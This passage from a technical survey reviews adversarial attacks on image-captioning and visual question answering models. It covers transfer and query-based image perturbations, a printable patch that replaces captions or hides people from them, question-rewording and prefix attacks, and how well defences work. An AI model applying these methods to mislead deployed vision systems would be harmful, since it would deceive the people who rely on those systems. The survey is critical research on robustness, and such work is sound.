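| 1 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.198 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.245 | 0.066 |

The two models' captions for the same clean image had a similarity of 0.352. This is a sensible ceiling for how closely a transferred attack could match its target, because each target was Show-and-Tell's caption for some other photograph, and Show-Attend-and-Tell's caption for that photograph would score about 0.352 against it.

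Chen and colleagues called their examples "highly transferable" because 0.245 is close to 0.352. But even captions of unrelated pictures share some wording, and the 0.066 in the last row is a fair estimate of how much. The strongest setting's 0.245 is 63% of the way from 0.066 to 0.352, and the same calculation with METEOR scores gives 64%. Transfer was therefore substantial but incomplete. The averages don't show whether most images transferred partly or some transferred fully and others not at all.

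It also took a much larger perturbation. An $L_2$ norm of 21.8 is about ten times the 2.213 that the white-box attack needed, and raises the root-mean-square change from half a brightness step to 5.4. The last doubling made almost no difference, since a norm of 11.0 already gave a similarity of 0.240. At 3.3, the weakest setting in the table, the attack covered only 15% of the distance. "Highly transferable" thus fairly describes images that the attacker has deliberately made stronger than Show-and-Tell requires, but not Show-and-Fool's ordinary output.

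In one of the stronger examples, Show-and-Tell captioned an altered photograph of a bathroom "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard," and Show-Attend-and-Tell captioned it "A man on a surfboard in the air."

Chen and colleagues also tried a third captioning model, NeuralTalk2, with an even larger norm of 38. They report a BLEU-4 of 0.440 "between the original and transferred adversarial captions". This is excellent transfer if "original" means Show-and-Tell's captions for the altered images, but if it means the captions of the clean images, the attack barely changed them.

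### What a shared encoder confounds

Attacks appeared to transfer even better between VQA models. Xiaojun Xu and colleagues tested the 100 hand-picked cases in which the target answer was plausible but wrong. Of the images altered to fool MCB, 79 also made N2NMN give the target answer, and 60 of the 100 altered to fool N2NMN also worked on MCB. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that almost no targeted examples transferred between models.

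The difference between 79 and 60 is probably too large to be due to chance. One possible reason is that the attack gave its targets higher probabilities on MCB than on N2NMN, so the images made for MCB could lose more probability on the other model and still produce the target answer. Show-and-Fool's images also transferred better when they were made with a larger logit margin.

However, both VQA models use the same pre-trained ResNet-152 to extract image features, and Xu and colleagues credit this for the good transfer. The two models have the form $g_A(f_A(x))$ and $g_B(f_B(x))$, where $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is everything after it. If $f_A=f_B$, the altered image gives the second model the same features as the first. The test then shows only whether $g_B$ maps those features to the same answer as $g_A$, and the attacker has in effect already used the second model's encoder to compute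 the perturbation. By the usual definitions, this is a gray-box attack.

Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell are an intermediate case because both used Inception-v3, but fine-tuning had given their copies different weights, and Show-Attend-and-Tell takes its features from an earlier layer. Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice of CNN doesn't significantly affect robustness. Their main transfer test can't support this because it used the same type of CNN in both models. The only other evidence is the NeuralTalk2 result, which is ambiguous.

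*Ask, Attend, Attack* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner test, which keeps Lapid and Sipper's feature-matching attack but changes the encoder it uses. With the target model's own encoder, the attack raised the METEOR score between the model's caption and the target text from 0.201 to 0.414 on ViT-GPT2 and from 0.210 to 0.382 on Show-Attend-and-Tell. With CLIP's encoder, it had almost no effect, and the scores were 0.206 and 0.211. Chaturvedi and Garain had found much the same when they exchanged images between captioning models with different encoders.

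These results suggest that much of the early success in transferring chosen captions and answers came from the shared encoder. But CLIP is only one substitute, and an attack designed for transfer might do better.

### A generator trained for transfer

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, designed such an attack, but it is untargeted. Their generator turns a photograph into a perturbation in a single pass, changing no pixel value by more than 16 brightness steps. They trained it on 6,000 images from Flickr8k, a small collection of captioned photographs, with Show-Attend-and-Tell as the white-box model. Training minimises

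$$L = L_{\text{feature}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{match}} + 2\,L_{\text{language}}.$$

- $L_{\text{feature}}$ is the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for the altered image and for the clean one.
- $L_{\text{match}}$ measures how well the altered image fits its true caption. Two extra networks, trained beforehand, place images and captions in a common space where matching pairs lie close together. The comparison covers both the whole image and individual regions and words.
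- $L_{\text{language}}$ is the log-probability of the true caption, so minimising it makes that caption unlikely.

The table gives CIDEr scores before and after the attack. The first model is the one used in training, the next two have the same design but different training data, and the last five have different designs.

| Target model | Clean | Attacked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, Flickr8k | 55.9 | 25.6 | 54% |
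| Show-Attend-and-Tell, Flickr30k | 47.2 | 22.4 | 53% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, MSCOCO | 102.1 | 53.5 | 48% |
| FC (no attention) | 104.4 | 66.3 | 36% |
| Top-down | 117.2 | 73.5 | 37% |
| Att2in | 115.7 | 73.2 | 37% |
| Transformer with bottom-up features | 123.2 | 70.8 | 43% |
| Transformer with ViLBERT features | 116.5 | 77.7 | 33% |

About two-thirds of the damage carried over to models with other designs. The transformers were no more robust as a group than the recurrent models. The most affected model gets its features from an object detector instead of a plain grid, which suggests that an attack can spoil captions even when the encoder works quite differently.

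Wu and colleagues' generator still did only moderate damage. With changes of at most 8 steps, it lowered the MSCOCO model's score from 102.1 to 92.5, whereas Ganeshan and colleagues' encoder-only attack had ruined Show-and-Tell's captions at the same limit.

Wu and colleagues also compared their generator with older attacks on the Top-down model, under the same bound of 16 steps. Show-and-Fool's images lowered the score to 88.7, FGSM's to 87.8 and I-FGSM's to 94.2. Single-step FGSM transferred better than its iterative version, probably because the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to one model. Random noise lowered the score by 1.7 points, FGSM by 29.4 and the new generator by 43.7, so the older attacks were much more effective than noise, although Wu and colleagues describe them as only slightly better.

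The captions were also mostly grammatical, unlike those from the untargeted attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell described earlier. Forty people judged six of them and found the caption grammatical and clear in 220 of 240 judgments. Most of the objections were to a caption about a group of birds sitting on a bed.

Finally, Wu and colleagues tried the attack on a commercial captioning service from Tencent, which produces captions in Chinese. The service described a clean photograph as a puppy standing on grass and the altered version as a man standing on a path in the woods. They show only this example and give no success rate.

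### Searching by query

An attacker who can query the target model doesn't need a substitute for it. Two attacks from 2024 use differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. It keeps a population of altered images and makes new ones by adding a scaled difference between two members to a third:

$$v = x_1 + F\,(x_2 - x_3).$$

The attacker sends each new image to the model and keeps it if its caption suits the attack better than the caption of the image it would replace. The differences between images in the population start large and shrink as the images become more alike, so the search automatically takes smaller steps.

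The search is difficult because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and a caption gives very little information about which ones to change. Both attacks therefore use an attention map from another model to decide where to search.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *AICAttack*, added up Show-Attend-and-Tell's attention weights over all the words of a caption and kept the half of the pixels with the highest totals. The search chose 500 or 1,000 of these pixels and changed their colour values by up to 50 steps each. The goal was only to lower the caption's BLEU score against the human captions.

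The attack was tested on Show-Attend-and-Tell and on BLIP, a newer transformer model. The table gives the drop in BLEU score on MSCOCO, on a 100-point scale.

| Choice of pixels | Show-Attend-and-Tell: BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | BLIP: BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.9 | 13.0 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Attention, each word separately | 17.0 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| Attention, summed over words | 18.8 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 6.6 |

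The attack lowered Show-Attend-and-Tell's BLEU-2 score of 50.4 by over a third and BLIP's score of 48.9 by about a fifth. The Show-Attend-and-Tell test was also less strictly black-box, since the attention map came from a model of the same design.

Using attention to choose pixels made little difference. Choosing them at random did almost as much damage to Show-Attend-and-Tell, and choosing them separately for each word worked less well than random choice. The attack also tended to improve as Li and colleagues enlarged the candidate region, which suggests that its strength didn't come mainly from narrowing the search.

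Li and colleagues also retrained Show-Attend-and-Tell on adversarial images and concluded that this made it more robust, but their results for the full training set suggest otherwise. They report that the attack lowered the BLEU-1 score of the model without retraining by 59.1 points, whereas in their main experiment the score fell by 12.7. The two numbers add up to 71.8, the model's score on clean images, so the reported falls are apparently the scores that remained after the attack. If so, the model scored 56.7 under attack after retraining with 5,000 added adversarial images, slightly below the 59.1 it scored without retraining.

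### Steering a caption by query

Zeng and colleagues set themselves the harder task of getting a chosen caption from a model that returns only text. Their method has three stages:

1. **Ask.** The attacker picks a theme, such as "photograph", and queries the model with randomly altered versions of the image. The nouns, verbs and adjectives in the captions closest to the theme form a list, and the attacker writes a target sentence with words from it.
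2. **Attend.** CLIP's text encoder finds the ImageNet category closest to the target sentence. An ordinary image classifier then produces a heat map of the regions that count towards that category.
3. **Attack.** Differential evolution searches for an image whose caption is close to the target, allowing larger changes where the heat map is brighter. Each new candidate also moves towards the best one so far.

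The heat map shrinks the space the attack has to search, even though the attack scales the allowed changes back up to a fixed average size. If two pixel values can each vary over a range of 10, the area to search is 100. Ranges of 16 and 4 have the same average, but the area is only 64. Over 196,608 values, the reduction is enormous.

The table gives METEOR scores against the target sentence at the larger of two perturbation sizes, an average change of 25 per pixel value.

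| Attack | ViT-GPT2 | Show-Attend-and-Tell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.210 |
| Feature matching with the model's own encoder | 0.414 | 0.382 |
| Query attack without Ask | 0.398 | 0.364 |
| Query attack without Attend | 0.541 | 0.642 |
| Complete query attack | 0.696 | 0.855 |

The complete attack did much better than the gray-box attack, despite having less information about the model. Ask accounts for this advantage, since without it the query attack scored slightly lower than feature matching on both models. Zeng and colleagues' examples show the effect of writing the target caption with words from the list. The model returned "A bird is flying through air", which used listed words, almost unchanged, but when the target was "The helicopter is hovering in the sky", which used none of them, it produced "a man is holding a knife in his hand".

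The attacker can therefore choose only among sentences that the model tends to write for images close to the original. Show-and-Fool restricted its targets similarly, but here the options also depend on the image being attacked.

Attend seems to have helped more here than attention did in AICAttack. However, the scores had standard deviations of about 0.2 over ten runs, so the gain on ViT-GPT2 is uncertain. Show-Attend-and-Tell was again easier to attack than the transformer, though the gap was smaller at an average change of 15. There, the complete attack scored 0.617 and 0.556 respectively.

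A query attack is also easy to notice. On ViT-GPT2, the search used 40 candidates and took about 46 rounds on average, or more than 1,800 queries per image, not counting those in the Ask stage. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could stop the attack by limiting queries. Their average change of 25, if they measured it in brightness steps, is also larger than the maximum that Wu and colleagues allowed for any single value.

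### A patch that works through a camera

All the attacks so far alter an existing digital image. In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instead designed a patch that a person can print and wear in front of a camera. The patch has to work in any scene, since the attacker doesn't know what else will be in the picture. It doesn't have to blend into the photograph, so the attacker can use any colours within its small area.

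Zhang and colleagues attacked Show-Attend-and-Tell (their abstract calls it Show-and-Tell), Att2in and Bottom-up Top-down. The first two use CNN features from a grid covering the whole image. Bottom-up Top-down uses an object detector to propose regions and passes only their features to the decoder, so a patch outside every proposed region would have no effect.

The first patches were designed to fool only the encoder, treated as a classifier. A patch designed to produce the label "bus" put a bus into 40.4% of Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions, and a "bird" patch put a bird into 32.1%. But the captions often still described the real content, as in "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass", and the patches removed words for people only about 11% of the time.

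The full attack therefore acts on every stage of the model, with a loss made of four parts:

- **Detection.** For the model with an object detector, this part encourages the detector to propose regions that contain the patch and to score them highly enough to keep.
- **Attention.** The second part moves the decoder's attention onto the patch, but only for words that describe content, such as "bird" and "water". Too much attention on the patch gave captions like "A bird is flying over a bird".
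- **Caption.** This is essentially Show-and-Fool's margin loss.
- **Smoothness.** The last part penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which printers and cameras don't reproduce well.

Zhang and colleagues randomly changed the patch's size, angle, brightness, contrast and position throughout training to account for variation in how a camera would capture it. This technique, called expectation over transformation, optimises the pattern to work on average over all these versions.

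They measured two kinds of success. In a caption makeover, an unrelated target sentence replaces the caption. In keyword hiding, the caption no longer mentions a person. For the filmed tests, four volunteers wore a 30-centimetre paper patch designed to produce the caption "A bird is flying over a body of water". The table compares percentage success rates for digitally inserted patches and printed patches filmed in 1080p.

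| Model | Makeover: digital, six targets | Digital, bird target | Filmed, bird target | Hiding: digital, six targets | Filmed, bird target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | 90.3 | 87.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 100 |
| Att2in | 84.8 | 90.2 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 100 |
| Bottom-up Top-down | 65.3 | 72.5 | 91.8 | 71.9 | 100 |

The printed patch did better than the digital one, even though it took up slightly less of the picture (5% against 6.25%). The choice of scenes probably explains this. The digital tests used thousands of different photographs and random patch positions, whereas each filmed test used 150 consecutive frames of one person wearing the patch. Those frames are nearly identical, so each filmed figure is effectively based on a sample of four people rather than 600 independent pictures.

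The patch also needs a reasonably sharp image. On Att2in, makeovers succeeded in 95.4% of frames at 4K resolution, 68.9% at 480p and only 16.7% at 360p. Averaged over all five resolutions, the success rate was 73.1% for makeovers and 92.4% for keyword hiding. With an ordinary lens, the makeover success rate stayed above 80% up to 2.9 metres from the camera, where the patch filled 2.9% of the picture. A longer lens extended this to 8.7 metres.

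Zhang and colleagues also adapted Show-and-Fool's optimisation to the same training data. The adapted attack never achieved a makeover, while their new attack had a success rate of 87.8% on Show-Attend-and-Tell. They attribute the gap to the detection and attention losses, but the detection loss doesn't apply to that model, and they didn't measure how much the attention loss contributes. The random transformations or the optimiser could also account for part of the gap.

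The patch transferred less well than the white-box results might suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models but reported transfer results only for models with the same encoder, because, they said, features are hard to transfer between encoders. Keyword hiding still succeeded 70.1% of the time on average, but makeovers succeeded only 31.3% of the time. So a shared encoder doesn't guarantee that a chosen sentence will transfer, though it seems to have helped chosen answers transfer between VQA models.

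Existing defences did little to stop the patch. JPEG compression and blurring weakened it only at strengths that also damaged captions of ordinary images. PatchCleanser, a defence for classifiers, covers different parts of an image in turn and looks for a label that stays the same across the masked versions. A caption can change slightly with every mask, even when the patch is hidden, so the masked versions seldom produce the same caption.

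The weakness also persisted in models that came after the CNN-RNN architecture. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) reports that an attacker with full access to BLIP can make it produce chosen captions with 94–96% success by changing just 7 of 577 image patches.

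## Changing the question instead of the image

A VQA model also takes a question, so an attacker can leave the image alone and change the wording. An attacker can change a pixel by an amount too small to see, but words are discrete, so anyone who reads the question can see a replaced word. Attackers therefore try to preserve the question's meaning.

Changing a question can expose two opposite faults. A model is oversensitive if a harmless change alters its answer, which is the fault that adversarial images exploit. It is insensitive if its answer stays the same when the question's meaning changes in a way that calls for a different answer.

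### Measuring how much each word counts

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found both faults in Kazemi and Elqursh's model, which scored 61.1% on the validation set of the original VQA dataset. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

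Here $F$ is the probability of the model's answer, $x$ holds the numbers that represent the question's words, and $x'$ is a baseline, an empty question about the same image. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the empty question turns into the real one, and the integral adds up the gradient along the way. A word can therefore receive a substantial attribution even if the gradient is almost zero at the real question because the answer's probability is already close to 1. The attributions of all the words sum to the difference between the answer's probability with the question and without it.

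Suppose the probability of "very" is $F=0.1+0.7h^2+0.1hs$, where $h$ and $s$ are the strengths of the words "how" and "symmetrical". Both strengths equal $\alpha$ along the path, so "how" gets $\int_0^1 1.5\alpha\,d\alpha=0.75$ and "symmetrical" gets $\int_0^1 0.1\alpha\,d\alpha=0.05$. These add up to 0.8, the full rise in $F$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

The numbers are invented, but the words come from the paper's main example. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the model correctly answered "very", with high attributions for only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". Mudrakarta and colleagues then changed words with low attributions. The model was insensitive to these changes, still answering "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were, and even how fast the bricks were "speaking".

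Across the dataset, nouns and other informative words often had very low attributions, while "what", "how" and "there" had high ones. When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from every question, the model kept more than half of its accuracy.

This result is less damning than it sounds. With no question at all, the model already kept 44.3% of its accuracy, or about 27 percentage points. Mudrakarta and colleagues took this to show that it relied largely on the image, but by Agrawal and colleagues' figures, always answering "yes" to the yes/no questions would score about the same without using the image. Questions beginning with "what color" make up 9% of the dataset. If the model answered 60% of these correctly from the word "color" and the image, it would gain about five points and reach 53% of its original accuracy. The result may therefore show little about how the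 model handles other questions.

### From attributions to attacks

To measure insensitivity on a larger scale, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had a low attribution, such as "tweet" or "childhood". Among the questions the model had originally answered correctly, 75.6% kept the same answer, averaged over ten nouns. Some of these unchanged answers are hard to count as errors, because many of the new questions make no sense and the model has to pick from a fixed list of answers. On yes/no questions, random guessing would also leave about half of the answers unchanged.

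Their other attack exposes oversensitivity by putting a phrase with no content in front of the question. They built the phrase from generic words with high attributions, and for comparison also tried phrases made of words with low attributions.

| Phrase before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
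| Worst of these three for each question | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Worst of these three for each question | 46.9% |

The paper's headline result, a fall in accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, combines the three attacks, so a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right with every phrase. The strongest phrase alone lowers accuracy to 31.7%. Still, the phrases chosen by attribution lowered accuracy by 28 points on average and the comparison phrases by 9, which is good evidence that the attributions identify words that influence the model's answers.

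Mudrakarta and colleagues attribute the success of image attacks to oversensitivity, and that of their own attacks to models' excessive reliance on a few words. But that reliance can make a model oversensitive to those words as well as insensitive to the rest. If a model treats "many" as a signal to give a number, replacing the other words may not change its answer, while adding "in not many words" to a question about colour may make it answer with a number.

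### Related questions as noise

Huang, Dao-Duc and colleagues (2017), in *A Novel Framework for Robustness Analysis of Visual QA Models*, instead added whole questions after the original one. They call the original the main question and the additions basic questions. For example, "How old is the car?" might be followed by "How old is the truck?", "How old is this car?" and "How old is the vehicle?"

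The basic questions come from a pool of 186,027 questions in the VQA training and validation sets. A sentence encoder turns each one into a vector of 4,800 numbers. Huang and colleagues then rebuild the main question's vector $b$ as a weighted sum of the vectors in the pool, which form the columns of a matrix $A$:

$$\min_{w}\;\tfrac12\|Aw-b\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

This is a LASSO problem, in which a penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them to zero. The remaining weights serve as similarity scores. Huang and colleagues kept the 21 highest-scoring questions and appended them in seven groups of three, from most to least similar, so the first group should add the least noise and the seventh the most.

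The scores don't measure similarity exactly, because LASSO weights each question by what it adds to the combination. A near-duplicate of a question already in use can therefore get a low weight. For "What is the cat sitting on?", the version beginning "What's the cat" ranked tenth, while "What is the giraffe sitting on?" ranked fifth. Huang and colleagues attribute such cases to the sentence encoder.

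They summarise robustness in one number. If $D$ is the absolute change in accuracy, as a fraction,

$$R_{\text{score}}=\mathrm{clamp}_0^1\!\left(\frac{\sqrt m-\sqrt D}{\sqrt m-\sqrt t}\right),\qquad t=0.0005,\quad m=0.2.$$

The clamp keeps the result between 0 and 1. A change of up to 0.05 points scores 1, and a change of 20 points or more scores 0. For a fall of 5.85 points, the score is $(0.447-0.242)/(0.447-0.022)=0.48$. Because of the square roots, the score drops fastest when the fall in accuracy is small. Going from no fall to one point lowers the score by 0.18, but going from ten points to eleven lowers it by only 0.04. Because $D$ is an absolute value, a model would also score lower if the added questions improved its accuracy.

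The table shows percentage accuracy with the general pool, and the $R_{\text{score}}$ for the first group of questions from both that pool and a separate pool of yes/no questions.

| Model | No addition | First group | Seventh group | $R_{\text{score}}$, general | $R_{\text{score}}$, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM Q+I, no attention | 58.0 | 44.5 | 39.2 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| MUTAN, no attention | 60.2 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
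| MUTAN, attention | 66.0 | 56.9 | 52.5 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| MLB, attention | 65.8 | 57.1 | 53.0 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| HieCoAtt with ResNet-200, attention | 61.8 | 55.2 | 49.5 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| HieCoAtt with VGG-19, attention | 60.5 | 54.6 | 48.9 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models with attention are generally more robust. The results with the general pool support this, but most of the models also differ in other ways. The closest comparison is between MUTAN with and without attention, where attention reduced the fall by only one point with the general pool and increased it by two with the yes/no pool. The two HieCoAtt models did best, perhaps because they also attend to the words of the question and so can give the additions less weight. Some models also cut off long questions, which would remove part of the noise.

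It's doubtful whether this counts as an adversarial attack. The ranking uses only the text of the questions, every model gets the same additions, and nothing is optimised against any of them. Huang and colleagues call the additions noise. The test measures how well a model handles this one kind of noise, and an attacker who searched for the most harmful additions would presumably do more damage. The prefix attack is closer to an adversarial attack, because Mudrakarta and colleagues used the model's gradients to choose the words, although they wrote the phrases by hand.

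Additions to a question can also make the correct answer unclear. *Assessing the Robustness of Visual Question Answering* (Huang, Alfadly and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the work, argues that very similar additions wouldn't change a person's answer but that less similar ones could mislead people too. The drops in accuracy with the first group are therefore better evidence of a fault in the models than the larger drops with the seventh.

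### Questions from blind users

In some uses of VQA, people normally pad their questions with polite or conversational phrases. The VizWiz dataset, for example, contains photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them, often in a conversational style. In *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, Halbe (2020) added similar phrases before or after these questions. VizWiz was too small for reliable attributions, so Halbe computed them on VQA 2.0 with one model and tested the resulting phrases on two other models.

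The score of Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge, fell from 53% to 38.2% when the question began "in not many words what is the answer to". With no question at all, Pythia scored 35.4%, so adding the phrase lowered the score nearly as much as deleting the question. The share of questions that Pythia labelled unanswerable rose from 58% to 97%. This failure is safer for a blind user than a confident wrong answer, but it makes the system almost useless.

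The choice of words mattered less on Halbe's other model, which used Kazemi and Elqursh's design and scored 48.8% on the original questions. The phrase "in not many words" cut its accuracy to 44.5%, and "answer this for me", a weak comparison phrase in the earlier work, cut it to 45.9%.

Halbe also tested for insensitivity by replacing words to change a question's meaning. Pythia usually replied "unanswerable", which Halbe took as a sign of robustness. But Pythia also gave that reply to 58% of the original questions, so many of these answers may not have changed. A test with absurd questions is more convincing, since Pythia answered "unanswerable" more than 90% of the time when asked about things that appeared in none of the photographs, such as flags.

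### Training on altered questions and images

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, used altered inputs to train a VQA model, the question-answering version of Bottom-up Top-down. They altered both inputs:

- **Questions.** A translation system turned each question into French and Portuguese and back into English. Tang and colleagues kept the paraphrase with the best similarity score, and penalised those that changed too much of the text. They made the paraphrases before training, without consulting the VQA model.
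- **Images.** At each training step, two rounds of I-FGSM altered the features of the image regions. The attack didn't touch the pixels, so there may be no photograph that would produce the altered features.

Four people judged 100 of the paraphrases and found that 84% were similar in meaning to the originals. Each training example gave four altered pairs, each combining either the original question or its paraphrase with features attacked using one of the two wordings. Training included these pairs only from epoch 10 to epoch 15 of 25, because using them until the end lowered accuracy on unaltered data.

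| Validation data | Ordinary training | With altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Paraphrased questions | 54.0% | 63.2% |
| Image features altered by I-FGSM | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Both altered | 22.1% | 43.6% |
| Image features altered by a stronger attack (PGD) | 18.1% | 22.6% |

This training raised accuracy on clean images, whereas the attention penalty slightly lowered it. Paraphrases alone brought accuracy to 64.7% and altered features alone to 65.1%, so the two gains largely overlap. Adding random noise to the features didn't help.

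The protection against rewording looks strong. The share of answers that changed under paraphrase fell from 36.7% to 18.8%, and some of the remaining changes may be legitimate, since not every paraphrase kept the meaning. However, the test paraphrases came from the same translation system as the training ones, so the model may have adapted to the way that system rewords questions.

The training protects much less against image attacks. Two steps of 0.0625 can change a feature by at most 0.125, whereas the stronger attack allowed changes of 0.5. The training recovered less than five points against that attack.

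### Rewording questions for current models

Large vision-language models still change some answers when a question is reworded. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) had a language model write ten rephrasings of each question in NaturalBench, a set of deliberately difficult questions about ordinary photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every wording for 67% of the questions. It was right on 85% of those, compared with 79% overall, so a changed answer is a useful sign that the model may be wrong.

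Adding unnecessary detail to a question can also lower accuracy. In *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had models add unneeded descriptions to questions from VQA 2.0 and asked people to check that the answer stayed the same. On yes/no and counting questions, accuracy fell by a relative 4.8% on average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.3% for LLaVA-7B. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 12.5% on average, but this depends heavily on a 38% fall with descriptions written by Gemini. The 38% figure is doubtful because the same pairing gave a fall of only 8% in the group's earlier study, *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025).

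In *OpenView* (2025), rephrasing every question lowered GPT-5's multiple-choice accuracy only slightly, from 64.0% to 62.9%. But average accuracy can stay stable even when answers change, because some become correct as others become wrong. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing questions about tissue slides caused no measurable loss of accuracy in four systems, although 8% to 23% of the answers changed.

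Consistency doesn't prove that a model is using the image, either. SlideChat, the most stable system in that study, scored 74.8% with the slide and 74.4% without it. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found a similar pattern with chest X-rays. When questions were reworded, MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 9.4% of them, while its smaller version did so on 18.2%. But when a blank picture replaced the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one. On the 500 questions that had caused the most changes across models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had flip rates of 19% and 23%, which will overstate their rates on ordinary questions.

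Models also show signs of insensitivity to changes in the question. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), three open models gave the same answer to different wordings of a colour question about 94% of the time. When a question about size became "Which is smaller?", agreement was only 48% to 54%, about what guessing would produce. A model that followed the meaning would have consistently reversed its answer.

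*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes training aimed at such contradictions. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered that a street scene did not have more people than cars, then answered that the number of people was greater. The model trained for consistency correctly answered "No" and "less".
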